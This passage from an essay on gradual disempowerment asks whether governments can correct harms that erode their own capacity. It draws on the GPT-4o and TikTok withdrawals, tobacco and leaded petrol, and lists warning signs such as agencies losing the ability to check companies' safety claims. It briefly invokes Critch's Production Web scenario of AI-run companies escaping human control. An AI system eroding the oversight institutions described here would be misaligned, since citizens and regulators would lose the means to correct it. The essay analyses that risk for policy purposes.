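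Two recent cases show how users can delay the withdrawal of a product. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. TikTok is a more striking case, although the law against it was passed for reasons of national security. Congress required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The app, which had about 170 million American users, shut down for less than a day. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the owner gave up control of the American business only a year later.

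Neither delay lasted. OpenAI has since discontinued GPT-4o, and TikTok's owner eventually complied. Trump had other reasons to spare the app, which he believed had helped him with young voters. Still, users only had to switch to another model or video app. A hospital whose staff had forgotten how to work without its software would be in a much weaker position, and the companies in Critch's Production Web are an extreme case of the same problem.

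### Tobacco and leaded petrol

Rich and entrenched industries have lost such fights before. American cigarette companies disputed the evidence that smoking causes cancer for decades, and governments relied on tobacco taxes. In 1965, when Congress first required warnings on cigarette packets, about 42% of American adults smoked. By the early 2020s, after advertising bans, higher taxes, lawsuits and restrictions on smoking indoors, fewer than 12% did.

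Leaded petrol is an even closer comparison, because lead damages the brain. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure, mainly from car exhaust, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Lead thus impaired the faculties that voters and officials needed to deal with it. The industry also paid for most of the research on lead's safety for about forty years. Yet the Environmental Protection Agency began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

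These precedents suggest that a harm can impair the public's judgement without disabling the government. But correction was slow, since leaded petrol had been on sale since 1923. Reformers also had advantages that they may lack with AI. The geochemist Clair Patterson could measure lead in seawater and polar ice without the industry's permission, whereas an outsider can't run experiments on a company's feed. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet new pollution limits, which gave another powerful industry a reason to want unleaded petrol. Finally, neither tobacco nor petrol companies supplied the tools that officials used in their own work.

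AI could shorten the delay by making supervision cheaper. An agency could have a language model check a company's advertisements or chatbot replies, as El and Zou did with their trained models' messages, instead of paying inspectors to read a small sample. The agency would need access to the messages, and preferably a model from a different company. Cheaper analysis would have helped the air quality board less, because hardly anyone answered its enquiries.

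### A remedy with a deadline

If a harm weakens the institutions that could correct it, a remedy that would work today may not work later. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues instead that most of the work can wait, because disempowerment is slow, and once it is under way people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help them respond.

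Which view is right depends on whether a government learns faster than it loses the ability to use what it learns. In the welfare example, the government needed three years to learn but had only two. A government that doesn't know its deadline could rush into a bad rule, which can also be hard to remove. The case for acting early is stronger for measures that keep later choices open, such as retaining trained staff, securing access to companies' data, and requiring a tested way to switch off any system that a public service relies on. The Oxford economist Carvalho recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions, which could limit how much power any one company gains in the meantime.

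Several signs would suggest that time was running out:

- The share of public revenue that comes from people's work falls for several years, and governments spend less on those people's health and education.
- Legislators stop sponsoring rules that most of their voters want, especially where industry money has defeated a colleague.
- An agency can no longer check a company's safety claims with its own staff and data, or can do so only with that company's model.
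- Companies replace their products faster than researchers can study them, so that each finding concerns a version nobody uses any more.
- An outage of a day or two stops a public service because nobody remembers how to provide it by hand.
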